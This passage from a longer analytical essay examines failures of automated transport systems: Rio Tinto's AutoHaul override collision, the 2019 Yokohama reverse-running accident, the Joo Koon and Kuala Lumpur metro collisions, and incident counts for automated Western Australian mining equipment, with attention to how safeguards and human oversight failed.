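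Rio Tinto also said it was confident that its signalling, AutoHaul and operating procedures were safe. If the override was already out of use, they could have been safe when the company said this, even if they were not safe on the night of the collision.

The union describes two safeguards against a mistaken override. A supervisor has to check and approve the controller's work, and a driver who receives the override has 30 seconds to respond before the train brakes automatically.

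The second safeguard makes the collision harder to understand. Nobody was on board to respond, so the brakes should have come on after 30 seconds. Perhaps the timer did not run in autonomous mode, or the onboard computer responded in place of a driver. Either would be a serious flaw, because the safeguard would not have worked on driverless trains, which needed it most.

A flaw like that would also fit ONRSR's interest in how Rio Tinto managed changes. The override was new, and the company had designed it for trains with drivers, although most trains on the railway had none. Before the company introduced it, someone needed to ask what a driverless train would do if it received an override, but whether anyone did is not public.

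### Checking that a command has reached the right train

As with driverless haul trucks, a controller in charge of several trains can send a command to the wrong one.

The simplest check on the on-site override would be software that blocks it for any train in autonomous mode. According to the union, no such train should ever have received one, so the block would not have prevented any legitimate use. It would not help if the controller chose the wrong one of two attended trains. To catch that error, the system could require the controller to first register the disabled train and the locomotive going to fetch it, and then reject an override for any other train.

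The receiving train could also identify itself. Railway staff already do this by voice, and ONRSR describes repeating an instruction back to the controller as standard practice. Before a derailment killed two rail workers at Wallan, Victoria, in 2020, the company managing the track had dropped that step as part of a makeshift arrangement. ONRSR found that the direct cause was excessive speed by a driver who did not know the arrangement had changed.

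A machine's reply should give the train's number, position and mode, because the wrong train can send "received" just as easily as the right one. The override should take effect only after the controller has compared these details with the rescue request. A reply from a loaded train south of the wagons, in autonomous mode, would not have matched the request on any of them.

A supervisor's approval is a weaker check if the supervisor looks at the same screen as the controller, because someone who sees a train number already filled in may just agree with it. The check would be more independent if the supervisor had to enter the number from the crew's request and the system compared the two entries.

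Asking a driver to acknowledge a command also has limits, because a driver can press a button out of habit. Typing a short code read out by the shunter would take more attention, and a driverless train could not do it unless someone had programmed it to.

These checks all concern the command. Another check would confirm that the track is clear, which is difficult even on railways with drivers. In 2022, two trains collided near Cloncurry, Queensland, after a controller extended one train's permission to proceed. The controller had limited means to verify that the section ahead was clear, according to the ATSB's *Ore train collision near Cloncurry final report*, so safety depended more on the crew seeing an obstruction in time.

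A driverless train would need a sensor to do the crew's part. ONRSR has described a Rio Tinto feasibility study of infrared and daytime cameras that could recognise people and other obstructions on the track, though the public accounts of the collision do not mention the train having them. As an illustration, a loaded ore train travelling at 70 km/h and slowing by only 0.2 metres per second squared would need about 945 metres to stop. To stop it in time, a camera would have to detect an unlit wagon at night from nearly a kilometre away. Even a camera with half that range could apply the brakes early enough to make the collision less severe, whichever train the controller had selected.

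## Yokohama, 2019: an unattended train leaves in the wrong direction

At 8.15 pm on 1 June 2019, an unattended train left Shin-Sugita station in Yokohama, Japan, on time but in the wrong direction. Shin-Sugita is a terminus, and the train ran backwards for 24.5 metres before hitting the buffer stop at about 25 km/h. The collision injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

Nobody has published findings on the Rio Tinto collision, but the Japan Transport Safety Board investigated this accident and published its findings in detail. Its *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces the accident to a broken wire and explains how the train's design let this send it the wrong way.

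Early counts of the injured were lower. The Japan Times reported 14, and the City of Yokohama's *金沢シーサイドラインの列車事故について* (2019), a report to a city committee, gave the fire service's figure of 15 people taken to hospital. The operator had too few staff at the station to take everyone's details. It has since prepared contact cards to hand out after an accident so that injured passengers can contact it later.

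### How the train changes direction

The Kanazawa Seaside Line is 10.8 km long and carries about 53,000 passengers a day in rubber-tyred trains on a concrete track. It opened in 1989 with drivers, and its trains have run unattended since 1994. The train in the accident belonged to the 2000 series, which entered service in 2011 to replace the original 1000 series.

When a train reverses at a terminus, its last car becomes its front car. A computer at the station sends the new direction to the train's onboard unit, which passes it to relays in the end cars. The relays switch on one of two cables that run through the train to the motor controllers, the outbound cable for travel away from Shin-Sugita or the inbound cable for travel towards it.

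If both cables were live, the controllers treated this as a fault and would not drive the motors. If neither was live, they kept the last direction they had received, although this should not happen on a healthy train either.

### The outbound cable breaks

The outbound cable broke in the front car while the train was between stations on its 7.15 pm run from Shin-Sugita. The train's event recorder logged the cable going dead. The train then completed that trip and another one before the accident:

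| Departure | Direction commanded | Live cable | Direction the motors drove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.15 pm, before the break | Outbound | Outbound | Outbound |
| 7.15 pm, after the break | Outbound | None | Outbound, from memory |
| 7.43 pm | Inbound | Inbound | Inbound |
| 8.15 pm | Outbound | None | Inbound, from memory |

On the first trip, the direction in memory happened to be right. The inbound cable still worked, so the second trip was normal and left "inbound" in the controllers' memory. At Shin-Sugita, the controllers received a command to drive but no direction, so they drove the train inbound again. When investigators later cut the outbound cable on another train at the depot and set it to go outbound, it also went inbound.

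The cable had been wearing out for years. It was in a bundle of 107 wires and cables that had rested on the edge of a steel rail in the car body, probably since the train was built in 2013. The rail was 1.5 mm thick and had a rough, square edge. The cable's insulation was only 0.4 mm thick because the manufacturer had used lightweight wire to limit the load on the tyres and track. Vibration rubbed the insulation away until the wire touched the rail, and the resulting short circuit melted the wire.

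The workers who installed the bundle could not see the rail behind it, and nobody inspected the wiring there afterwards. Testing that current flowed through the wires counted as checking the wiring, but a wire can pass that test while resting on a sharp edge. The operator's monthly inspection, 11 days before the accident, recorded the wiring as good, although inspectors could not see this part without taking equipment apart.

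A circuit breaker might still have prevented the accident. The cable's breaker was rated at 15 amps because it also supplied the motor controllers. The short circuit sent about 65 amps through it for 0.27 seconds, too briefly to trip it. The Board calculated that a separate 5-amp breaker for the direction circuit would very likely have tripped. The emergency brakes would then have come on, and the train could not have left.

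### The station received the wrong confirmation

Before letting a train leave, the station computer compared the direction it had commanded with the direction the train reported. At 8:14:40 pm, it sent the command to go outbound. One second later, it received confirmation that the train had changed from inbound to outbound.

The onboard unit took this confirmation from a different cable, which selected the driving desk at the front of the train. That cable was intact. The signals went as follows:

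Station computer → onboard unit → relays, which switched on two cables:

- **Desk cable (intact)** → onboard unit → station computer received "outbound" → train could depart
- **Outbound cable (broken)** → motor controllers received no direction → motors drove inbound

The station computer was comparing its command with a signal that did little more than repeat that command. The match showed that the relays had selected the right desk, but it did not show what had reached the motors.

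The designers used the desk cable because reporting the direction cables would have caused errors when a train corrected its position. A train that stopped slightly too far along a platform could inch backwards by swapping the live direction cable while keeping the same desk. If it had reported its direction cables, the station computer would have received a direction that did not match its command and registered an error. The original design reported the direction cables, but the operator and the vehicle manufacturer changed it during the design meetings, following the practice on the 1000 series.

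The designers avoided false errors during inching, a minor manoeuvre, but gave up the station's only check on the motors' direction. They could have kept the check and made an exception for inching, though that would have made a safety function more complex.

A system can report on a command from several points along the command's path. The desk cable was an early one. A check at the far end of the outbound cable would have revealed a break anywhere along it, and the motor controllers could have reported the direction they were about to use. Wheel rotation is the best evidence, but it is available only once the train is moving, so a safe system needs one check before departure and another just after. The same choice arises with an AI agent, which can report either that it ran a command or that it checked the result.

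### Why nothing stopped the train

The train had a function to detect backward movement. It applied the emergency brakes if the wheels turned against the commanded direction at between 3 and 20 km/h for more than a second. But it took the commanded direction from the same two cables as the motor controllers. Both cables were dead, so it had no commanded direction to compare with the wheels' movement and did not apply the brakes.

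This safeguard would probably have prevented the collision if it had worked. The train took about eight seconds to reach 25 km/h, an average acceleration of 0.87 metres per second squared. At that rate, it would have passed 3 km/h after one second and met the conditions for braking after two. By then it would have moved less than two metres and been travelling at about 6 km/h, with more than 22 metres left to stop.

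The station also had overrun protection, which brakes a train if it goes too far towards the end of the track. The train picked up the track signals through an antenna in its front car. Because the desk cable had made the outbound end the front, the active antenna was at the end farthest from the buffer. It was still receiving a signal that allowed 40 km/h, and the train was within that limit. By the time the antenna entered the protected section, the train had already pushed 86 mm into the buffer.

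The two protections failed for different reasons. One depended on the broken cable, while the other relied on the intact desk cable and checked for danger at the wrong end of the train. A third protection would not have helped much if it had used the signal from either cable.

The buffer could stop a train at up to 10 km/h, with help from the train's brakes. At 25 km/h, the train had about six times as much energy, and its motors kept driving it for a fraction of a second after the impact. The emergency brakes came on only because the shock briefly opened a door in the third car.

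Japan had already had a serious accident at the end of an automated line. On 5 October 1993, a train on Osaka's New Tram overran its stopping point at Suminoekoen, a terminus, and hit the buffer. The transport ministry's list of major rail accidents, *重大な人的被害を生じた運転事故（昭和63年以降）*, gives the number of injured as 215 but doesn't give a cause. Japan Today reports only that investigators blamed a "system glitch". Overrun protection is meant for trains like the one in Osaka, which was going the right way but went too far. The Board knew of no earlier case of an unattended train running in reverse, which may be why the designers at Yokohama had not prepared for one. The Yokohama train was nearly empty that Saturday evening, and a full one could have produced far more injuries.

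### What the dispatchers could see

Three dispatchers were on duty in the control room. One looked after power and other equipment, and the other two watched all the trains and stations. They had camera views of every platform and could stop any train remotely.

No alarm sounded before the train left. The first sign of trouble was a message that its emergency brakes had come on, which happened after it hit the buffer. A passenger then called on the intercom to say the train had gone backwards and people seemed to be hurt. Station staff also reported many injuries. The dispatchers looked at the platform camera, saw the train against the buffer and stopped every train on the line. Shin-Sugita is one of only three staffed stations on the line, and its staff were on the train by 8.18 pm.

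A dispatcher watching that platform would have had eight seconds before the impact to notice the wrong movement, select the train and stop it, and braking would have taken several of those seconds. Two people watching 14 stations could not realistically be relied on to do this. A driver at the outbound end would have felt the train move backwards almost at once and could have braked.

The event recorder had logged the dead cable before the train left the other terminus at 7.43 pm, at least half an hour before the accident, but nothing sent that information to the control room. An alarm at that point would have given the dispatchers time to take the train out of service without having to react quickly.

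### Parts that were safe in other trains

The memory in the motor controllers came from trains with drivers. The manufacturer said the memory helped the controllers recognise which way the wheels were turning during regenerative braking, when the motors slow the train by generating electricity. Ishida and Yamamoto (2022), in *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse*, add that only that manufacturer made this kind of controller.

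On an ordinary train, the memory was harmless because the drive command could reach the motors only after the direction was set. The 1000 series sent the direction and drive commands separately, but its controllers had no memory. The 2000 series had both the memory and the separate commands.

| Train | Does the command to drive depend on a direction command? | Do the motors have a stored direction? | Result of a broken direction cable |
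|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary train with these controllers | Yes | Yes | The motors do not drive |
| 1000 series | No | No | The motors do not drive |
| 2000 series | No | Yes | The motors drive in the last direction |

The vehicle manufacturer had chosen both designs partly because of their good records. But each record came from a train in which another feature made a broken cable safe, and nobody had any experience of the two designs combined.

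### Who was responsible for the whole train?

The operator had never replaced its trains, and the vehicle manufacturer had never designed a train of this type. They signed a contract in December 2008 and began design work immediately. Over the next year and a half, they held 32 design review meetings and 31 other meetings that included the equipment manufacturers.

The Board interviewed the companies and found that they had understood their roles differently. The operator thought that the vehicle manufacturer was responsible for designing the entire train, including its equipment, and for making it work with the existing line. The vehicle manufacturer thought that its job was to fit the equipment together, and that each equipment manufacturer was responsible for the safety of its own product. The operator and the vehicle manufacturer each believed that the other had been in charge of the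 design review meetings.

The vehicle manufacturer also said it could not know everything the devices exchanged with one another. Equipment manufacturers withheld some details as trade secrets, and the vehicle manufacturer said they were withholding more as electronics advanced.

The companies also had different understandings of the two devices that mattered most. The vehicle manufacturer believed that the controllers used their memory only for braking, but the company that made them used it for driving as well, and assumed that the rest of the train would command them to drive only after confirming the direction. The vehicle manufacturer saw the detection of backward movement as an important protection against collisions and relied on it as a backup if a train moved the wrong way, while its supplier considered it a secondary function for trains that roll back slowly when starting uphill.

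The specification stated that the controller would keep the previous direction if both cables went dead, but not what would happen if a command to drive then arrived. The vehicle manufacturer received the specifications at the end of the design work and said that nobody had pointed out their unusual features.

All the companies told the Board that they had never imagined a train running backwards like this. Participants in the design meetings had considered broken cables in some of the control circuits, but not in the one that set the direction. Several of the vehicle manufacturer's departments carried out a separate review and recorded "no finding" under safety and the environment.

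It is hard to blame the omission on haste alone, given the number of meetings. The meetings covered drawings, layouts and equipment in great detail, but nobody had the job of working out what the whole train would do when one part failed. The Board warned that people who rely on experience can study a design many times without realising they have left something out.

Failure Mode and Effects Criticality Analysis suits this hazard well because it starts from broken parts. But it would have worked only if the controllers' manufacturer had taken part, because the effect of a broken outbound cable depended on a detail that only that company fully understood. System-Theoretic Process Analysis would have needed the same knowledge, although drawing the feedback to the station computer might also have exposed the problem with the desk cable.

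### Changes to the trains

The operator made four changes to the direction system:

1. A train cannot depart unless a direction cable is live, and it now reports the state of these cables to the station. The cables form a loop, so that the onboard unit can read them at the far end.
2. The motor controllers drive only when exactly one direction cable is live.
3. The emergency brakes come on if the wheels turn while both cables are dead.
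4. Trains no longer inch backwards automatically. Staff correct the position by hand.

The second change addresses the accident most directly, because the motors can no longer drive when the direction is missing. The fourth change removes a relay that could itself have reversed the train by mistake. It also removes the reason for reporting the desk cable.

The operator checked the wiring on all its 2000 series trains and added protection wherever cables ran close to the car body. That protection alone would have been a weak remedy, because in the Board's vibration tests the deepest damage to the insulation was about as bad with a protector on the metal edge as without one. The changes to the controllers and brakes should keep the train safe even when another wire wears through.

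A drawback of the new design is that if a direction cable breaks between stations, the train stops there, whereas the old design would have carried its passengers to the next platform. A compromise would be to let the controllers use their memory until the next station and then hold the train there. On 1 June, that would have taken the train out of service soon after the cable broke. But the train would have had to run for a few minutes with no working detection of backward movement, and the designers would have had to be sure that it could not change direction on the way. Stopping at once is simpler to design and test, though someone may then have to rescue the train.

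The remedies were not new, and the designers of Yokohama's 2000 series could have found a safer arrangement on almost any similar line in Japan. Six other Japanese operators ran automated trains without drivers, one of them with an attendant on board. All six compared the direction from several sources before departure and kept the train still if the sources disagreed, according to MLIT's *「鉄道における自動運転技術検討会」第３回* (2019), a set of papers from a meeting on automated driving. A later comparison, MLIT's *無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会（第４回）* (2021), shows that only the 2000 series had the memory and would start with a broken direction cable.

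### Three months with drivers

Trains began running again at 11 am on 4 June, with drivers at the controls and the automatic speed protection still on. Japan Today reported that the operator ran about 60% of the usual number of trains and made them accelerate more gently.

The ministry meanwhile told the six other operators to watch departures from their termini closely. It brought all seven operators together with outside experts, and by 19 July this panel had confirmed that the planned changes at Yokohama would prevent a repeat. The Railway Technical Research Institute had evaluated the changes, and other operators already used similar measures. The panel also looked for other ways a train could reverse, such as a faulty relay that swapped the two direction cables, and found that the other operators' systems could deal with them.

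Drivers ran the line for 88 days, until automatic running resumed on 31 August with safety staff on board. On 6 September the trains began running unattended again, with staff watching the platforms at the termini. The operator could fall back on manual driving because its trains still had driving desks and it could find qualified drivers. A line designed never to need drivers might struggle to do the same.

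The Board addressed its recommendations to the transport minister, because the problem could recur wherever companies design a new unattended train. It wanted the ministry to instruct operators and manufacturers to do the following:

- Agree before design begins on who is responsible for the whole system, and compare what each company regards as standard for its equipment.
- Analyse systematically what could go wrong, and turn the results into safety requirements.
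- Verify that the finished design meets those requirements.

The Board also asked the ministry to consider writing these steps into regulation as automated trains spread. In February 2022, the ministry notified operators through its regional offices and wrote to three industry associations. Its letter, MLIT's *「無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道のシステム等の設計及び製造並びに改造時の安全性や信頼性に係る評価の適切な実施について」に関する対応について* (2022), offers the panel's report to the associations as a reference for their work. A reference is weaker than a rule and may not be enough to make a supplier disclose details it regards as trade secrets.

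## Failed trains on automated lines: Singapore, 2017, and Kuala Lumpur, 2021

On 15 November 2017, a metro train in Singapore ran into the back of a faulty train that staff were taking out of service. On 24 May 2021, a driverless train in Kuala Lumpur collided head-on with a broken-down train in a tunnel. In both cases, staff knew about the failed train and were dealing with it, but the signalling had stopped keeping other trains away from it. At Yokohama, by contrast, the dispatchers did not know anything was wrong until the train hit the buffer.

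Every train on the Singapore line had a driver, although the trains could drive themselves between stations, which is grade 2 on the scale of automation. Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line ran at grade 4.

### Joo Koon: two signalling systems on one line

In 2017, Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) and the metro operator SMRT were replacing the signalling on the East-West Line, which was about 30 years old. The old system divided the track into circuits about 200 metres long and allowed only one train into each. The new system, from the French company Thales, used radio and was called communications-based train control. A new extension at the western end had only the new system, so westbound trains switched from old to new at Pioneer station.

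East of Pioneer, the new system also ran in "passive mode", following the trains without controlling them so that engineers could check how it performed before relying on it. The most detailed public account of the collision comes from an enthusiasts' website, Land Transport Guru. It reports that Thales had kept the passive and active parts of the new system separate until the day before the collision, when it connected them. The site's other page on the accident, *Joo Koon Train Collision*, says they were connected two days before.

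### How the train lost its protective bubble

The first train left the depot at 5.38 am. Before it reached the main line, its onboard equipment developed a fault and could no longer communicate with the new system's trackside equipment. The new system could not maintain a normal protective bubble without position reports, so it put a bubble meant for an obstruction that cannot communicate around the train instead. The new system was responding as it should up to this point.

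This second bubble had to move along the track with the train. Just outside the depot, the train crossed a set of points, the movable rails that guide trains from one track to another. Engineers had not finished adapting the circuit there to the new system, and the passive software kept registering the points as "moving". Its designers had not allowed for this, so the software did not move the bubble across the points.

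The loss had no immediate effect, because the old signalling was in control and could still detect the train. The train carried passengers to the eastern end of the line and back across the city. Its driver could not notice the problem, since the new system's instruments were not visible on that stretch. In *LTA’s explanation raises more questions than answers*, opposition politician Gerald Giam (2017) pointed out that both bubbles had gone long before the collision.

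At Pioneer, the train switched to the new system, and the driver's panel finally showed a fault. The train could now move only in restricted manual mode, at up to 18 km/h. The driver told the control room staff, who decided to let the passengers off at the next station, Joo Koon, and send the train back to the depot.

According to Land Transport Guru, the active part of the new system would have put a new bubble around the train at this stage if Thales had not connected it to the passive part. Tests after the accident also showed that, in active mode, the software would have carried the bubble across the points. The flaw was therefore in software that could not have hurt anyone until that week, when its output began to affect trains carrying passengers.

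### The last protection

The missing bubble had no effect for a few more minutes. While the faulty train was travelling to Joo Koon, the system held the next train back because the route was in use. The faulty train reached the platform at 8.18 am, and its driver opened the platform screen doors with a manual switch, which closed the platform track to other trains.

A second train, running in automatic mode with 517 passengers, stopped 36 metres behind the first at 8.19 am. Once the first train was empty, its driver closed the platform doors so that the train could leave. That reopened the track, and the system treated the way ahead of the second train as clear. The second train moved off and hit the first about ten seconds later, at 16 km/h. The collision injured 36 commuters and two SMRT staff, according to Torque (2017), a motoring magazine.

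By then, the faulty train had lost every protection it had started with:

| Protection | What removed it | What staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Normal bubble | A fault on board, near the depot | Nothing until the train reached Pioneer |
| Bubble for a train that cannot communicate | The points outside the depot | Nothing until after the collision |
| Old signalling | The switch to the new system at Pioneer | This was routine |
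| Reserved route to Joo Koon | The train's arrival at the platform | This was routine |
| Closed platform track | The driver closing the platform doors | Nobody knew that it was the last protection |

Closing the doors must have seemed as harmless as deactivating the last light vehicle did at the Australian mine in 2019.

The LTA first gave a slightly different explanation, quoted in Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision*. It said the first train appeared on the new system as three cars long instead of six, so the second train miscalculated the distance between them. The later findings, as reported by Land Transport Guru, focus on the lost bubble and do not mention the three cars. In both versions, the system had no correct record of where the first train ended.

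### Why the driver did not brake in time

The second train had an emergency stop button. In parliament, transport minister Khaw Boon Wan first said the driver would have had to switch to manual mode before braking. According to Torque, another member questioned this, and Khaw later confirmed that the emergency brakes also work in automatic mode.

The train covered 36 metres in about ten seconds and was travelling at 16 km/h (4.4 metres per second) when it hit. These figures fit a train that accelerated for about four seconds and then held its speed. If its emergency brakes took one second to act and then slowed it at 1 metre per second squared, it would have needed about 14 metres to stop. To avoid the collision, the driver would have had to press the button within about seven seconds of the train moving off.

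The driver had seven seconds, which is long enough for someone who expects trouble, but had no reason to expect any. Drivers and controllers had learned in training that a train under the new system would always have at least one bubble. Trains in automatic mode also regularly close up behind the train in front, so the movement probably looked normal at first. By the time it was obvious that the train would not stop, the driver may have had only two or three seconds left. SMRT did not hold the driver responsible, which seems right.

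*Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018) confirms that neither the control room nor the drivers knew a bubble could be lost. Khaw said that if they had known, the second driver could have switched to restricted manual mode or used the stop button to keep the train in place. The control room could also have told that driver to wait until the first train had left, which would have caused a few minutes' delay.

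The training described how Thales intended the system to work. It would have been safer to teach staff what to do when they could not confirm that a train had a bubble, such as treating any train that was not communicating as unprotected and holding the train behind it.

### What Singapore changed

Thales finished adapting the circuit at the points the day after the collision. It also promised to change the software so that the bubble crosses a set of points regardless of their status. From 20 November, the LTA split the line between Joo Koon and the next station west, so that no train had to switch systems. Passengers took a free bus across the gap until late May 2018, when through trains returned on the new signalling. By April of that year, the LTA was testing new versions of the software at a simulation facility in one of its depots.

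Thales accepted full responsibility. In July 2018, when the LTA announced penalties against SMRT for two other incidents, it said the Joo Koon collision "was not due to actions by SMRT". That is fair regarding the software, but the public accounts do not show who decided to connect the passive and active systems while one set of points was still unfinished, or what they checked beforehand.

The accident was more likely than Khaw's statement to parliament made it sound. He said that the failures had to occur in a specific sequence, that Thales had not anticipated that sequence, and that the case had no precedent. But the unfinished points were where trains from the depot joined the main line, and the connection between the two systems was in place all day. Any train that left the depot that way with the same onboard fault could have lost its bubble and kept running without one. In the morning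 rush, another train would usually be close behind.

Thales's experience elsewhere also helped little. In March 2019, trains collided on a Hong Kong line that used the same product. Asked about the collision, Khaw noted in *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2019) that 86 metros used versions of the product, but that the software logic was tailored to each one. As with the motor controllers at Yokohama, a good record in one arrangement is weak evidence of how a new one will perform. Khaw also said that a repeat of Joo Koon was impossible in Singapore because the old signalling was gone.

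That is probably true of this particular flaw. But a busy metro can hardly avoid running old and new signalling together for a time, because the alternative is to close the line while engineers replace everything. A simpler precaution than splitting the line would have been to keep any train that could not communicate with the new system out of the area that system controlled. Land Transport Guru notes that trains could run between Pioneer and Joo Koon under either system. If the control room had been able to keep the faulty train on the old signalling, that signalling might have protected it all the way to Joo Koon.

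### Kuala Lumpur: both onboard controllers fail

Each train on the Kelana Jaya line carried a main onboard controller and a standby. On 24 May 2021, both failed on Train 40. The control room had to send a hostler, a staff member who drives a driverless train by hand.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6.42 pm | Train 40's main controller fails and the standby takes over. Passengers get off at the next station, and the control room sends the train to the depot automatically |
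| 8.13 pm | The standby fails. The train loses contact with the control room and stops in the tunnel between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations |
| After 8.13 pm | The control room holds Train 81, with 213 passengers, at KLCC. A hostler goes to reset Train 40 and drive it south to Dang Wangi station, where it can return to automatic operation |
| Before 8.33 pm | The hostler drives north, back towards KLCC. The control room releases Train 81, which heads south on the same track |
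| 8.33 pm | The trains collide head-on |

All 213 passengers were hurt, 47 of them seriously, according to Bernama's *Improvement of LRT operations* (2021).

The times are uncertain. WapCar (2021) puts the first failure at 6.42 pm, but Mohsen's *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes* (2021) and MalaysiaNow's *Technical problems, communication failure behind LRT collision, says transport minister* put it at 6.26 pm. According to a preliminary account in the New Straits Times (2021), Train 40 stopped at 8.21 pm and Train 81 left KLCC at 8.24 pm. The 8.24 pm departure is hard to accept, because the trains met only about 300 metres from KLCC, a distance Train 81 would not normally have taken nine minutes to cover. Either it stopped again on the way or it left later.

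On any of these timings, Train 40 stayed on the line for at least an hour and a half with only one working controller. The transport minister, Wee Ka Siong, called the failure of both controllers a coincidence. It may have been, but the published findings do not explain why either one failed, and a shared cause such as a bad power supply would have made the second failure much more likely.

The line's operator could have put a hostler on board as soon as the first controller failed. A hostler already on the train when it stopped would have known which way it was going. The hostler who went to Train 40 had at most 20 minutes to reach it in the tunnel, reset two controllers and start driving.

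### The procedures that staff missed

A nine-member committee, led by the transport ministry's most senior civil servant, Isham Ishak, investigated the collision, and Wee presented its findings on 10 June. The hostler should have reported the number of each track section to the control room while driving, and the controller should have asked for the numbers, but neither did. The controller could have worked out the train's position from one number and its direction from the next. Wee told reporters that poor conditions in the tunnel might have prevented the hostler from reading the section markers.

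The control room had been protecting Train 40 with a manual route reservation, which keeps automatic trains out of a stretch of track until someone lifts it. A controller was supposed to lift it only after Train 40 had returned to automatic operation. *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (Free Malaysia Today, 2021) reports that the control room released Train 81 without verifying that Train 40 had done so. Wee said the release followed inaccurate information that Train 40 had left.

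Releasing Train 81 looks like a more dangerous mistake than the hostler driving the wrong way. The ministry's first account, the day after the collision, blamed human error and concentrated on the hostler. But even if he or she had driven south as planned, an automatic train would have been coming up behind Train 40 as it moved slowly through a tunnel, out of contact. With Train 81 still at KLCC, a hostler driving north would have been approaching a stationary train and would have had some chance of seeing it and stopping.

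The reservation protected Train 40 only if the controller was right about where the train was. The software could have refused to lift the reservation until Train 40 was communicating again, with an override for a train that staff had towed away. That would have made the mistake much harder to make. Like Rio Tinto's recovery collision three years later, this accident happened after people had taken over a job that the signalling normally did.

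### What Kuala Lumpur changed

The committee made 23 recommendations to the line's owner, Prasarana, and its operator, Rapid Rail. By September 2021, the companies had carried out the five most urgent. When a train is driven by hand in a tunnel, two hostlers now do the job, one acting as safety officer. They carry powerful torches and a checklist. One new committee audits the track markers, and another reports the results of safety audits to senior managers.

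The companies also limited trains under manual control to 20 km/h. With a two-second delay and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, a train can stop from that speed in about 27 metres, and a hostler with good lights could see that far ahead. The limit doesn't slow an automatic train coming the other way, so the companies enlarged the reservation and added a buffer zone to make other trains stop farther from one that has lost contact.

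Astro Awani lists the longer-term recommendations, including regular recertification of hostlers and controllers, and simulations to test the written procedures. Isham told reporters that a double failure seldom happens, and that there should have been a checklist for it. Practice matters too, because staff who almost never drive a train by hand in a tunnel will not learn to do it on the job.

The most useful recommendation was probably to improve the electronic detection of trains that have lost contact. With better detection, the controller could have seen Train 40 going north without hearing from the hostler. Singapore's old track circuits could detect such trains, which is why the faulty train there could cross the city safely without a bubble. Improving detection was one of seven measures that the committee expected to take more than six months, and in September Wee said that some of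 these needed more money and technical expertise.

### A summary instead of the full report

The committee's report went to the cabinet, and the public got a summary. WapCar described the summary as the full report, but critics complained mainly that the ministry had not released the full report.

Chung Yi Fan, a former ministry official, objected on the day of the press conference. In Malaysiakini's *Make full LRT accident report public, urges ex-MOT officer* (2021), he wanted a transcript of the conversation between the hostler and the control room, and asked whether the staff were properly trained and whether they were tired. Anthony Loke, Wee's predecessor as minister, added in Malaysiakini's *Loke* (2021) that none of the committee's experts had been at the press conference to take questions.

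Wee replied that there was no cover-up. In Free Malaysia Today's *No cover-up in report on LRT crash, says Wee* (2021), he said the committee's job was to find causes and that it had no authority to apportion blame. This does not really answer the critics, because an investigator can publish causes in detail without blaming anyone, as the Japan Transport Safety Board did for Yokohama.

Without a transcript, it is hard to know how to prevent a similar accident, because "miscommunication" could mean that the hostler reported the wrong direction, that the controller misheard, or that neither of them mentioned direction. Clearer wording might fix the first two problems but not the third. It is also unclear who wrongly reported that Train 40 had left, which may have been the most important mistake of the evening.

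When Loke later became minister again, he took a different approach and ordered the publication of a report on a failure that had disrupted 16 stations on the same line, according to Kumarappa's *16 LRT-station failure report to be made public, says Anthony Loke* (2022). After a derailment on another Kuala Lumpur line in May 2026, he set up a task force with no members from Prasarana and promised to publish the task force's report, according to Media Selangor's *LRT derailment* (2026).

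### Could a person have prevented the collisions?

| | Joo Koon | Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|
| What the control room knew | The first train had a signalling fault and was at the platform | Train 40 was out of contact and a hostler was with it |
| What it did not know | The train had no bubble | The train was going the wrong way |
| Missing protection | A bubble that the software had dropped | A reservation that the control room had lifted |
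| Who was on the approaching train | A driver, with about seven seconds to act | Passengers only |
| What could have prevented the collision | Holding the second train, which nobody had a reason to do | Asking the hostler for a track section number |

In Kuala Lumpur, the controller could have found out what was wrong by making a radio call, which the procedure required. In Singapore, the controllers followed their procedures, and nothing they could have asked either driver would have revealed the missing bubble. More training and checklists are therefore a reasonable response in Kuala Lumpur, but they would have done little at Joo Koon unless Thales had first discovered the flaw.

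A display could have helped in both places if it had shown what was protecting each failed train and warned the person about to remove the last protection. At Joo Koon, the software had already removed the bubble, so the system probably had the information to display. But the driver who removed the last protection did so by closing the platform doors, and would not normally be looking at a signalling display. An automatic rule that held the next train whenever the train ahead was not communicating would have been more reliable.

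A driver on Train 81 might have helped, since they could have seen Train 40's lights in the tunnel. But at 40 km/h, under the same braking assumptions as before, Train 81 needed about 84 metres to stop, and Train 40 was coming towards it. The driver would have had to brake almost as soon as the lights appeared, despite believing, like the driver at Joo Koon, that the system would not send the train into an occupied tunnel.

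## What the incident counts show

The accidents in Australia, Japan, Singapore and Malaysia show how supervised machines fail. Working out how often they fail, and whether drivers would have done better, requires incident counts, the hours the machines worked, and similar workplaces with drivers to compare against. The available figures suggest that driverless haul trucks hurt fewer people than staffed ones, mainly because nobody sits in them. The size of the improvement is much less certain than the mining companies' percentages make it look, and there is hardly any basis for comparing driverless trains with staffed ones.

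### Sixty-one incidents in Western Australia

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 incidents with automated equipment in the Western Australian regulator's database between January 2010 and May 2021. Haul trucks accounted for 53 of them and drill rigs for eight. They do not give a full breakdown of the truck incidents, but their descriptions cover about 47:

| Equipment | What happened | Incidents |
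|---|---|---|
| Haul truck | A staffed vehicle entered the truck's permission line (seven collisions) | 18 |
| Haul truck | The truck lost traction | 10 |
| Haul truck | A mechanical or electrical part failed | 10 |
| Haul truck | Something went wrong while a person was driving | 3 |
| Haul truck | A worker switched the truck to manual mode by accident | 1 |
| Haul truck | The truck reversed into a parked truck | 1 |
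| Haul truck | A worker recovering a truck drove it into another's path | 1 |
| Haul truck | Two trucks moved off as workers boarded them | 1 |
| Haul truck | A tyre gave off smoke | 1 |
| Haul truck | Lightning struck the truck | 1 |
| Haul truck | Not described | 6 |
| Drill rig | The rig hit or nearly hit another rig | 3 |
| Drill rig | The rig hit an earth bank or a trough | 2 |
| Drill rig | The rig caught fire or gave off smoke | 2 |
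| Drill rig | The rig hit a parked light vehicle | 1 |

The number not described could be slightly higher, because the worker recovering a truck was driving it by hand and may also be counted among the three in that row.

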